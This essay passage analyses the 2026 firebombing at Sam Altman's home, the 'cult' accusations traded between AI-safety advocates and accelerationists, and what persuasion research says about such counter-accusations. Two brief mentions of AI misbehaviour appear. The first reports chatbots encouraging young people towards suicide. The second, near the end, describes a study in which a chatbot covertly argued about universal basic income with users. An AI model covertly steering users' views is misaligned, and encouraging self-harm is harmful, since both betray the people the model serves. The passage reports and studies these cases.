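Others made the accusation without the word "cult". Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). He also misquoted the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and called the attack "the logical outcome" of that slogan. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the doomers had a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity" and that their ideas "do have consequences".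 Wright (2026), in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, quotes both men. OpenAI's official statement blamed only the attacker.

Safety advocates could answer the cult charge of 2023 with better arguments about AI, but Andreessen's new post was about a leader's control over followers. A cult, in the popular sense, has a leader whose followers obey him, so he shares the blame for what they do. In 1971, for example, a jury convicted Manson of murders that his followers had carried out, because prosecutors showed that he had ordered them.

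Andreessen therefore needed evidence that the suspect had been given orders, or at least influenced, and the public evidence for either is thin. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, says in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that the suspect joined its public Discord chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. It says he held no role in the group, attended none of its events and made no explicit call for violence on the server. In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, the investor Garry Tan nonetheless calls him a "PauseAI member" and the attack the "predictable endpoint of an ideology". PauseAI has an obvious reason to distance itself from him, and one of its moderators began deleting his messages before colleagues intervened. But investigators can check how many messages he posted and what they said.

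Moderators warned the attacker about one message. *Fighting technology is futile* (Dee, 2026) reports that he wrote in December 2025, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A group that meant to produce attackers would hardly have warned him. Yudkowsky, whom he recommended to his Instagram followers, had also told readers for years not to use violence. If Yudkowsky had the hold over his readers that Manson had over his followers, this reader would not have attacked.

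The claim of legal responsibility is weaker still. Since 1969, the US Supreme Court has protected even open calls for lawbreaking, unless the speaker intends to cause immediate lawless action and is likely to succeed. A book asking governments for a treaty falls far short of that standard.

### How safety advocates answered

Safety organisations quickly condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, told The Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that it would be wrong to blame the safety community. But he said people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a licence for extreme acts, so preventing radicalisation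 has to be "an active, ongoing effort".

Yudkowsky replied at length in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. Religion News Service reported that he put some of the blame on accelerationists, but he doesn't call them a cult or a religion. He spends most of the essay arguing that violence by individuals could not stop superintelligence, even if someone abandoned all moral scruples.

He argues that if one executive quits or dies, the company appoints another, and if one company fails, its rivals buy the chips it would have bought. Shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death, in his view, but would not save 5% of humanity. He thinks only a ban enforced in every country could work, and only governments can enforce one. He admits that this means force, including airstrikes on an illegal datacentre if diplomacy fails. But people can avoid the law's penalties by learning what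 it forbids, he argues, while they have no similar way to avoid being attacked by a stranger with a petrol bomb.

Yudkowsky compares an attacker to a parent who kills puppies to cure a child's cancer. One reader objected that an attacker probably sees Altman as one of the causes of the danger, so a closer comparison would be bombing nuclear power stations to end cancer. Another thought the attacker might hope to frighten others out of the industry. Yudkowsky's point about replacements is a better answer to the first reader than to the second, since fear could deter the replacements too. But he also says that violent movements lose public sympathy and fail more often than peaceful ones. A commenter who had reviewed research on protests was 80% confident that violent protests don't work but only 40% confident that they backfire. Another suspected that researchers seldom publish findings that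 violent protests work.

Late in the essay, Yudkowsky criticizes the conduct of some accelerationists, who he writes were goading safety advocates into violence both before and after the attack. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who had argued with Mike Solana over e/acc in 2023, collected examples in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. One user asked a campaigner, "why don't you go bomb a data center?" Another called believers who reject violence cowards. Yudkowsky infers that people who taunt an opponent expect to gain from the fight. That inference is uncertain, since some of them may only have wanted to show that safety advocates were insincere, but the posts are reckless whatever the motive. He also concedes that other accelerationists objected to them, and calls the offenders "bad apples and not a bad barrel".

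This is direct criticism. He comes close to a parity argument only once, when he remarks that people who insist that a belief in extinction justifies violence might themselves inspire violence by a disturbed listener who believes them. He says he won't make much of this, because they too have a right to say what they believe.

The taunts leave safety advocates with no acceptable answer, because those who support violence would be called dangerous and those who condemn it are accused of not believing their own warnings. But a person can believe a disaster is coming and still think a particular response is wrong or useless. People who feared nuclear war in the 1950s did not generally attack uranium companies, and few people took this as a sign that their fear was insincere.

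Mowshowitz also criticised his own side. He asked people who fear AI to stop calling developers "murderers" or "evil" and to stop saying that the companies had brought violence on themselves. He accepted plain statements of cause and effect, such as the title of Yudkowsky's book. He objected to PauseAI's statement, which presented its movement as the peaceful alternative to "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", because he thought it risked inflaming matters for little benefit.

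### What would show that a warning caused violence

The prosecutors' allegations, if proven, would be fairly good evidence that warnings about AI influenced the attacker. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) describes a young man who thought ChatGPT was "awesome" for cheating on homework and became a self-described "crusader" after reading critics such as Yudkowsky. In a podcast interview recorded in January, he called himself an "AI safetyist". The document police found referred to humanity's "impending extinction".

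Other influences are just as visible. The suspect spoke of "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", according to a CNN report carried by KRDO, a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of UnitedHealthcare. He may have taken his grievance from safety advocates but his method from Mangione. The document also told Altman to treat his survival as "a sign from the divine", a phrase that doesn't come from Yudkowsky, who is an atheist. The suspect's lawyer says his client was psychotic. Mowshowitz adds that nobody knows how much an online community changed him and how much he was already troubled and sought it out.

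To separate these causes, a researcher would have to compare people who believe the warnings with otherwise similar people who don't:

share of believers' attacks due to the warnings = (believers' rate − similar non-believers' rate) ÷ believers' rate

Suppose, hypothetically, that four in every ten million believers attack somebody each year, compared with three in every ten million similar non-believers. The warnings would then account for (4 − 3) ÷ 4, or a quarter, of the believers' attacks. Nobody has measured either rate, and one attack is very weak evidence about them. At the usual 95% confidence level, a single attack in a given period is compatible with an underlying average of about 0.03 to 5.6 attacks per period.

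The warnings might also change whom an attacker chooses without changing how many people attack. Dee favours something like this explanation, placing the case in a scattered series of violent acts against modern life, each of which "expresses itself in whatever vocabulary happens to be available". Days before the Altman attack, somebody had fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a datacentre, and the note left behind contained nothing about superintelligence. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, likewise treats the Altman attack as part of a slow rise in anti-technology violence. But Dee still holds the writers partly responsible, comparing such a warning, in the hands of someone already suicidal, to a loaded gun that nobody gave him and nobody hid.

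Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, makes the best case for a connection. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026), she argues that people who expect the end of the world tolerate more risk and accept more extreme measures, as recruits to the Islamic State did. She also cites the Zizians, a small group that broke away from the rationalist community and that reports have linked to six deaths. These examples show that apocalyptic belief can accompany violence, but it rarely leads to violence. In a 2022 poll that Abrams also cites, nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That would be about 100 million adults, almost none of whom have attacked anyone.

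Wright accepts that some speech makes bad acts more likely, and he thinks it is healthy to say so because speakers can then choose their words better. But he denies that speakers are morally or legally responsible for acts they neither wanted nor encouraged. One of Mowshowitz's readers disagreed, pointing out that drunk drivers go to prison for deaths they never intended but could have foreseen.

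The comparison has some force, but a true warning can save lives, whereas drunk driving benefits nobody. If a fire alarm starts a fatal crush on the stairs, whether the person who pulled it did wrong depends largely on whether they had good reason to think the building was on fire. So anyone who holds safety advocates morally responsible has to ask how likely an AI catastrophe is. Several critics skipped that question after the attack. One wrote that people who promoted the idea of AI ending humanity were contributing to violence and that "It has to stop", without saying whether the idea was true.

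### "Murder" by the same standard

Andreessen's rule that proselytisers answer for their followers would also apply to him. His 2023 manifesto called deaths that faster AI development would have prevented "a form of murder". A disturbed reader who believed that might decide to stop the supposed murderers, who would include regulators and safety researchers.

This is a proper parity argument, but he could point to three differences. No attack on a regulator has been publicly linked to his manifesto, whereas the suspect in San Francisco had read Yudkowsky. The manifesto says its enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. It also doesn't predict the end of the world, and such a prediction may move people to desperate acts more easily than a claim about delayed medicine. The first difference is partly luck, since a speaker doesn't control which of his readers falls ill. The second is real, but Yudkowsky's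 much more explicit instructions against violence didn't protect him from blame. Nobody has made the comparison between groups needed to test the third.

The word "murder" is in one respect more dangerous than "If anyone builds it, everyone dies," because it implies a culprit as well as a consequence. Mowshowitz wants safety advocates to give up the word, and he complains that accelerationists have used it to justify threats of their own. He also quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who said that an investor had called for violence against him.

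Lehane's version of the rule applies even to Altman. Altman told a Senate subcommittee that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and after the attack he wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified. Gizmodo replied to Lehane that executives had used such warnings as a sales tactic for years and were now telling everyone else to calm down. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* similarly asked who had inflamed the debate in the first place. RealClearMarkets, which is critical of the doomers, did not blame Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but found that the suspect's document echoed his language.

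Wright says the attack may have had causes other than warnings about AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has given $50 million to a political fund that opposes AI regulation. Someone who sees money blocking regulation may lose faith in lawful politics, and Wright sees no reason to give that possibility less weight than the influence of Yudkowsky's arguments. He doesn't blame Brockman for the firebomb either.

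### Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage that gives a large model most of its abilities. He gave up shares that would have vested two months later. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) reports that his post had more than a hundred million views within a day, though probably fewer people read it, since some scrolled past and others viewed it twice.

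The post made several claims, and different evidence would bear on each:

| What Coxon wrote | What could confirm or refute it |
|---|---|
| The people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Surveys of staff, or statements on the record |
| Executives sound calmer in the press than in private | Internal messages, or testimony from colleagues |
| Neither company is "acting responsibly" | Audits of their safety work and of what they choose to train |
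| No other human activity is as dangerous | Estimates of the risk from AI and from its rivals, such as nuclear war |

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, addressed the first claim within hours. He said Coxon was right and put his own odds of AI killing all humans within a decade above one in ten. Hubinger is only one senior colleague, and his decade ends several years after Coxon's deadline. Still, his agreement is stronger evidence than a denial would have been, because an outsider would expect a company's staff to deny such a claim.

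Elon Musk called the episode a psy-op, or psychological manipulation of the public. Others thought it was a publicity stunt, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful. This is less likely because Coxon gave up money and accused his employer of gambling with people's lives. His sacrifice is evidence that he meant what he wrote, though sincere people can be wrong about AI. Musk's reply also seems inconsistent with his own record, since he has called AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and runs a competing company.

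### Duncan's rationalists and Solnit's machine worshippers

Duncan published his essay eight days after the resignation, in the same month as Nathalie Maréchal's article on the "cult of AI". He argues that people need to understand who is making the warning to judge how serious it is. He writes that the loudest voices come from a 25-year-old internet subculture whose former members now staff the AI companies, the safety institutes and the charities that fund them.

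He has better evidence than Andreessen had in 2023. In December 2025 nearly five hundred people met in a Berkeley music hall for Secular Solstice, a yearly ceremony with readings and a 28-person choir. The chandeliers went dark one by one during the ceremony, and at the darkest moment its founder, Raymond Arnold, told the room, "I don't think we're gonna make it." Arnold has earnestly called himself the community's "village priest". Under a functional definition of religion, this is clearly religious practice.

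Duncan's evidence about conduct matters more to a cult charge than the choir does, because a choir harms nobody. That evidence includes the Zizians and psychological workshops that former participants call coercive. The workshops would be a good reason to ask how particular organisations treat their members. The Zizians are weaker evidence about the wider community, because they broke away from it, and Abrams notes that their leader does not represent it.

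This history has some bearing on the parts of Coxon's warning that depend on trust. If a close-knit group shares its fears at parties and ceremonies, fifty frightened researchers may amount to far fewer than fifty independent opinions. Duncan is right to raise this. But Geoffrey Hinton reached his fears after a career in academic research, not through the subculture, and no one can tell from facts about Solstice whether Anthropic's safety work is adequate.

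Rebecca Solnit (2026), a writer and climate activist, aimed her religious language at the other camp in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, subtitled "The Worshippers of Machines Versus Human Beings". She quotes Coxon at length, then reports her climate colleagues' view that nobody needs to wonder whether AI might destroy the world, because datacentres are already helping to do it by burning gas. She also cites a lawsuit accusing an insurer of using AI to deny care to elderly patients, and news reports of chatbots encouraging young people towards suicide.

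These are direct criticisms, and they would be just as serious if nobody at the AI companies found the technology exciting. Readers can also check them, whereas no calculation could show that the companies' managers worship anything. One of her examples is a 7.65-gigawatt gas plant planned for an Amazon datacentre in Texas. If the plant ran all year at full power and emitted 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, as an efficient gas plant does, it would emit about 27 million tonnes a year, or roughly half a percent of American emissions.

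Solnit's discussion of present harms, like Duncan's history, moves away from Coxon's subject. A government can limit emissions and still need to know whether a future system could escape control. The two labels also conflict in Coxon's case, because he spent three years making models more capable and then warned that they might kill everyone.

Even so, more people discussed the danger itself after his warning than after the firebombing. More than two dozen members of Congress said something had to be done, according to Duncan. By September 14, Amodei and Altman were both calling for slower development of large language models, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report. Solnit writes that many people questioned the chief executives' sudden willingness to slow down. Outsiders can settle that question more easily than a dispute about worship, because they can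 compare what the companies promised with the models they release next.

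## What persuasion research says about turning an accusation back

Nobody appears to have published a poll or experiment testing whether calling accelerationists or AI companies a religion changes anyone's mind. Two debates that might have provided some evidence fell through in 2023, and nobody appears to have surveyed Geoffrey Miller's audience in 2025. The closest evidence comes from research on how governments answer criticism, how people react to words like "cult", and how rude comments affect opinions about technology.

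If an AI safety advocate tells Marc Andreessen that he is the one with a religion, the counter-accusation also reaches Andreessen's followers, the advocate's own side and people who haven't made up their minds. The same words can win over one of these audiences and annoy another, so the value of an experiment depends on who took part in it.

### The accuser's followers

Commentators on foreign policy call tu quoque "whataboutism". In August and September 2021, researchers showed 2,452 American adults two invented news stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government mistreats refugees, and in the other it secretly gives $60 million to a candidate in a French presidential election. In both stories, the United States criticises the government and promises to punish it.

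The researchers randomly made the culprit Russia, Turkey or Germany, and varied its reply. Some participants read that it had no comment, and some read a denial. Others read that it accused the United States of double standards, and that independent fact-checkers had confirmed what it said about America's record. Compared with "no comment", the accusations had these effects:

| American conduct that the reply cited | Fall in approval of the US response | Fall in support for sanctions |
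|---|---|---|
| Similar and recent | 18 points | 10 points |
| Similar but decades old | 13 points | 9 points |
| Unrelated (torture of terrorism suspects) | 7 points | No clear effect |

The reply worked about as well for Russia as for Germany, so participants did not need to like the speaker.

This is the best evidence that tu quoque can persuade an accuser's own followers, since the participants were Americans reading about their own government. But the reply did not clear the foreign government, whose misconduct the stories presented as fact. It only made participants less willing to see their own country criticise and punish that government. The researchers estimated that doubts about America's sincerity accounted for nearly a third of the fall in approval, while a belief that the two countries were morally equal accounted for only about 5%. An accelerationist who heard a similar reply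 might stop trusting Andreessen to judge who is in a cult but still believe that safety advocates are in one.

The reply worked better when the two offences were more alike. This favours the parity argument, which holds the accuser to his own test. Quoting Andreessen's hope of driving intelligence "to infinity" closely matches his charge of millenarianism, while pointing out that he is rich does not. But even the unrelated accusation lowered the United States' approval by seven points, so an excuse reply can have some effect on an audience even if its logic is bad.

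The comparison with AI is loose because no fact-checker can certify that e/acc is a religion; the answer depends on the definition. In smaller experiments, one with 140 people and others with groups of high school students, participants usually found tu quoque more reasonable than a plain insult and less reasonable than a logical counterargument. These differences appeared for political and personal topics but not for scientific ones, so they may not fully apply to AI risk, which is partly a scientific topic.

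In January 2022 the foreign policy researchers ran a second experiment, with 3,200 adults, in which the American government responded to the accusation. Dismissing it as a distraction made no measurable difference. In the refugee story, admitting fault and describing improvements reduced the damage to approval by 11 points, and pointing to America's record of resettling refugees reduced it by eight. In the election story, none of the responses helped. If people react to cult charges in the same way, safety advocates would do better to acknowledge the workshops that former participants describe as coercive, and explain what has changed since, than to simply call the charge a fallacy.

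Insulting an accuser may turn the accuser's followers further against the side that replies. Druckman, Gubitz and colleagues (2019), in *How Incivility on Partisan Media (De)Polarizes the Electorate*, gave about 5,000 Americans an invented Fox News or MSNBC transcript about oil pipelines. The host either disagreed with the other party respectfully or called that party "parasitic" and "despicable". People who read insults from the opposing side's channel came to like their own party more and the other party less.

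The foreign governments in the whataboutism experiments made specific, checkable claims in the flat style of a news report. "You're the real cult" is much closer to what the angry host said. A safety advocate who quotes Andreessen's manifesto accurately might therefore lower followers' trust in Andreessen, while calling them cultists might strengthen it. Nobody appears to have tested the two approaches against each other.

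### The accuser and one's own side

The accuser is probably the hardest person to persuade. *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (Wood, 2016) describes earlier research on people who argued online about the September 11 attacks. They quickly argued back when someone called their views a conspiracy theory, and very few applied the term to themselves. Some accelerationists have accepted the religion label as a joke, as Guillaume Verdon did when he called e/acc a "meta-religion". People can react in either way without reconsidering their views.

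A sharp reply can put off one's own side. Druckman and colleagues found that people who read insults from their own side's channel liked their own party less and the other party more. This fits the complaints that Miller and Zvi Mowshowitz received from readers who shared their fears about AI.

But the pipelines were only a moderately important issue. People may forgive rudeness when they think a lot is at stake, and safety advocates who believe that AI could kill everyone might forgive a great deal. Even so, the finding should worry anyone who uses the counter-accusation mainly to raise morale.

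### What the word "cult" does to undecided listeners

In a 2004 survey, published as *The public perception of "cults" and "new religious movements"* (2006), Paul Olson asked 2,400 randomly selected Nebraskans how they would feel if a neighbour joined a religious group, and varied what he called the group. Thomson (2024) reports that more than 80% would be uncomfortable if it were a "cult", compared with 6.1% for a "new Christian church". The two names may have brought different groups to mind, though, perhaps an armed commune and a small congregation.

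The psychologist Jeffrey Pfeifer had already avoided this problem in *The Psychological Framing of Cults* (1992). His participants read about a young man who joins a group and goes through its indoctrination. Pfeifer told some that the group was the Moonies (the Unification Church) and others that it was the Marines or the Catholic Church. The rest of the description was identical, but participants' ratings of the methods and the young man differed significantly depending on the name.

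Pfeifer varied the names of real groups, not the word "cult", so his experiment mainly shows the effect of a group's reputation. Thomas and Graham-Hyde (2024), in *‘Cult’ rhetoric in the twenty-first century*, cite it a little loosely as evidence about the term. Their own 2021 survey drew more than 2,000 responses and found that people commonly use "cult" and see it as negative, but are more likely to see "minority religion" as neutral. They advertised the survey on social media, so the respondents were not a random sample. In the comments under the adverts, people used cult language against each other over Covid-19, much as others now do over AI.

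A listener can dislike a group and still believe what it says, and labels seem to have much less effect on belief. Wood asked 150 Americans to rate how likely various cover-ups and abuses of power were. Some read them as "conspiracy theories" and others as "ideas", and the average rating for the speculative ones was 2.46 out of 5 in both groups. He then gave 802 people a mock news article about an invented Canadian scandal. The headline referred to either "corruption allegations" or "conspiracy theories", and the average belief in the accusations was 4.89 out of 7 with the first headline and 4.81 with the second. Psychologists usually divide such a gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary:

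effect size = (4.89 − 4.81) ÷ 1.09 ≈ 0.07

An effect size of 0.2 is conventionally considered small. The experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect of that size, but it found no statistically significant difference.

Douglas, van Prooijen and Sutton (2021), in *Is the label "conspiracy theory" a cause or a consequence of disbelief*, repeated the test with 170 people and again found almost no effect. In three further studies, each with 150 to 199 people, they found that disbelief comes before the label, and that people are more willing to call a statement a conspiracy theory when they find it less plausible. "Cult" may work the same way. Andreessen already thought the fear of AI was a category error, so the word may express his disagreement without giving others a reason to share it.

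Harsher wording might have a larger effect. In a survey of 1,000 American adults, 47.8% of those who read a plain statement that Lee Harvey Oswald had help in killing President Kennedy strongly supported that view. Another group read that this "unjustified belief" was "just another conspiracy theory", and 29.6% of them strongly supported the theory. The label may not account for all of the difference, because people in the second group had to disagree with the sentence to show support for the theory, and survey respondents tend to agree with statements they read. The sentence also called the belief unjustified, which is a claim about the evidence as well as a label.

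The counter-accusation could make e/acc or an AI company less appealing to undecided listeners without changing how dangerous they think AI is. They might also conclude that both sides are cults and stop listening. That would hurt safety advocates more, because they need the public to demand new laws, while accelerationists mostly need governments to do nothing.

### Rude comments and new technology

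*The “Nasty Effect”* (Anderson, Brossard and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known study of rudeness and technology. It concerned nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of a billionth of a metre, and few people had firm opinions about the subject. In the experiment, as described in Live Science's *Trolls' Online Comments Skew Perception of Science*, a representative sample of 1,183 Americans read the same neutral blog post, followed by either polite or rude comments. One rude comment called readers idiots if they didn't see the benefits. The polite comments made the same arguments without the insults.

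The rude comments pushed people further apart on how risky nanotechnology was, depending on how religious they were and whether they already supported the technology. In an account from the team's university, the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Ashley Anderson explained that people facing an unfamiliar issue often fall back on an existing value, such as their religious faith. A reply about false gods encourages religious listeners to do this, and might not interest other listeners.

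The effect may not be reliable. *Gibt es den "Nasty Effect"?* ("Is there a 'nasty effect'?", 2020), a German-language study, repeated the experiment with 162 people in Zurich. The rude comments had no detectable effect on views of nanotechnology. They affected views of nuclear power, but only in combination with people's earlier attitudes. With about 80 people for each technology, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, so it weakens the original finding but doesn't refute it.

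How rude a message seems also depends partly on the reader. *Incivility Does Not Exist* argues that researchers should measure whether people perceive a message as uncivil, because the message's effect depends heavily on that perception. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives "doomer" and "accelerationist" as examples of name-calling in a debate that has begun to turn tribal, yet Andreessen's manifesto proudly declares a belief in accelerationism. E/acc's cult jokes could likewise amuse one listener and alarm another.

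*Toxic Talk* cites earlier research finding that incivility can make people think society is more polarised. An undecided person who reads an exchange in which each side calls the other a cult might conclude that nobody holds a moderate view of AI, when many people do.

### Tests of arguments about AI

Tests of messages about AI have mostly compared one danger with another. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. The survey used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions that showed four messages and asked for the most and least compelling, so they saw each message about three times on average.

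Messages about jobs and children did best, messages about human extinction did worst, and those about inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction fell in between. None of the messages dealt with "playing God", the companies' beliefs or the replacement of humanity by machines, and no published test appears to compare those arguments with the six themes. The survey ranked messages against each other and didn't measure whether anyone's opinion changed, so even the lowest-ranked message could be persuasive.

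A separate poll by the Seismic Foundation, one of the organisations involved, is more relevant to the companies' motives. It covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. Some 42% believed that AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% believed that they do. Direct criticism of the companies' conduct therefore has a fairly receptive audience. A critic who adds that the companies worship a machine asks those people to accept a second, much more doubtful claim.

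Arguments about the danger itself seem able to persuade people who are new to them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a March 2026 Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that included a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. Among the 89 people who answered the same survey before and after, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and nobody raised it.

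These people chose to attend, there was no comparison group, and nobody knows how long the change lasted. They also heard a full discussion, whereas people in the message test saw single sentences, which may be why extinction did so much better at Harvard. Wilson reports a pilot in which 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after about three minutes with educational material. That is weaker evidence, because people who have just read a warning can easily guess the answer the researcher wants.

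Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with a 2023 statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Common reasons for disagreeing were that other problems mattered more, that AI would not cause extinction, and that it was not a threat yet. A safety advocate can answer these objections with evidence about AI, but not by showing that Andreessen resembles a preacher.

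### Why growing concern is not evidence

The timing of public interest in AI regulation doesn't support the idea that critics' rhetoric about AI companies has made people more worried about AI. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. By then people had been calling accelerationism a religion for about two years. Some polls showed growing concern about particular harms such as job losses and deepfakes, but concern about losing control of AI had held steady at around 60%.

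Since then, many other things could have changed people's minds. AI has become far more capable, and Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 reached a very large audience. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that safety groups were trying to recruit online science educators, including the hosts of the YouTube channel Veritasium, and that most Americans already supported government rules for AI.

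The counter-accusation has probably reached too few people to matter much nationally. A simple formula gives the size of its effect:

change in national opinion = share of people who hear the argument × average change among them

If 5% of adults heard the argument and support for regulation rose by three points among them, national support would rise by 0.15 points. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so it could not detect the change, let alone show what caused it. The argument could still matter if the few who hear it include senators or their staff, but a national poll would not show that either.

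### An experiment that would answer the question

An experiment could separate the counter-accusation from everything else that happens in the news. Researchers would show everyone a short version of Andreessen's cult charge and then randomly assign each person to one of four conditions:

- The cult charge alone, followed by neutral text so that all the versions are equally long.
- The charge and a factual rebuttal, which answers his arguments that AI has no motive to kill and that the fear of it is untestable.
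- The charge and the counter-accusation, with accurate quotations from accelerationists.
- The charge, the rebuttal and the counter-accusation together.

The most practical comparison is between the last version and the rebuttal alone, which would show whether a safety advocate who already has a good answer gains anything by adding "and you're the one with a religion". A fifth group that never saw the cult charge would show whether the charge did any harm.

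*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains suitable questions, such as how far people agree, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation, and whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to society. Researchers should also measure trust in each camp, because the work on labels suggests that trust could fall while beliefs about AI stay the same.

The experiment would have to be large. Say that 50% of people favour regulation after one version and 53% after another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, researchers need:

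people per condition = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.53 × 0.47) ÷ (0.53 − 0.50)² ≈ 4,350

An experiment with four conditions would need about 17,400 people. If the effect were as large as the 18-point drop in the whataboutism experiment, about 115 people per condition would be enough. But an effect that large is unlikely on a subject people have argued about for years, and a small experiment that found no effect would prove very little.

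Testing each audience separately raises the required number of participants again. If, hypothetically, one adult in ten sympathised with the accelerationists, researchers would have to recruit 43,500 people per condition at random to find 4,350 sympathisers. It would be cheaper to recruit sympathisers directly, for instance through technology forums, and to do the same for AI safety supporters. There are too few accusers to test in an experiment of this kind. The best available evidence about them would be whether they publicly withdraw or qualify the charge.

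Researchers should test a polite and an insulting version of the counter-accusation, since Druckman's results suggest that followers would react very differently to the two. They should also survey participants again a month later, because a change of opinion that fades within days is of little use to a campaign for new laws.

Even a clear survey result might overstate the effect outside a survey. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which 3,160 people used a chatbot in their ordinary lives. With some of them, the chatbot covertly argued about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation within a survey moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The effect in ordinary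 use was small mainly because people seldom raised the subject on their own. Most people probably don't often discuss whether accelerationists have a religion either, so the same limit may apply to that argument.
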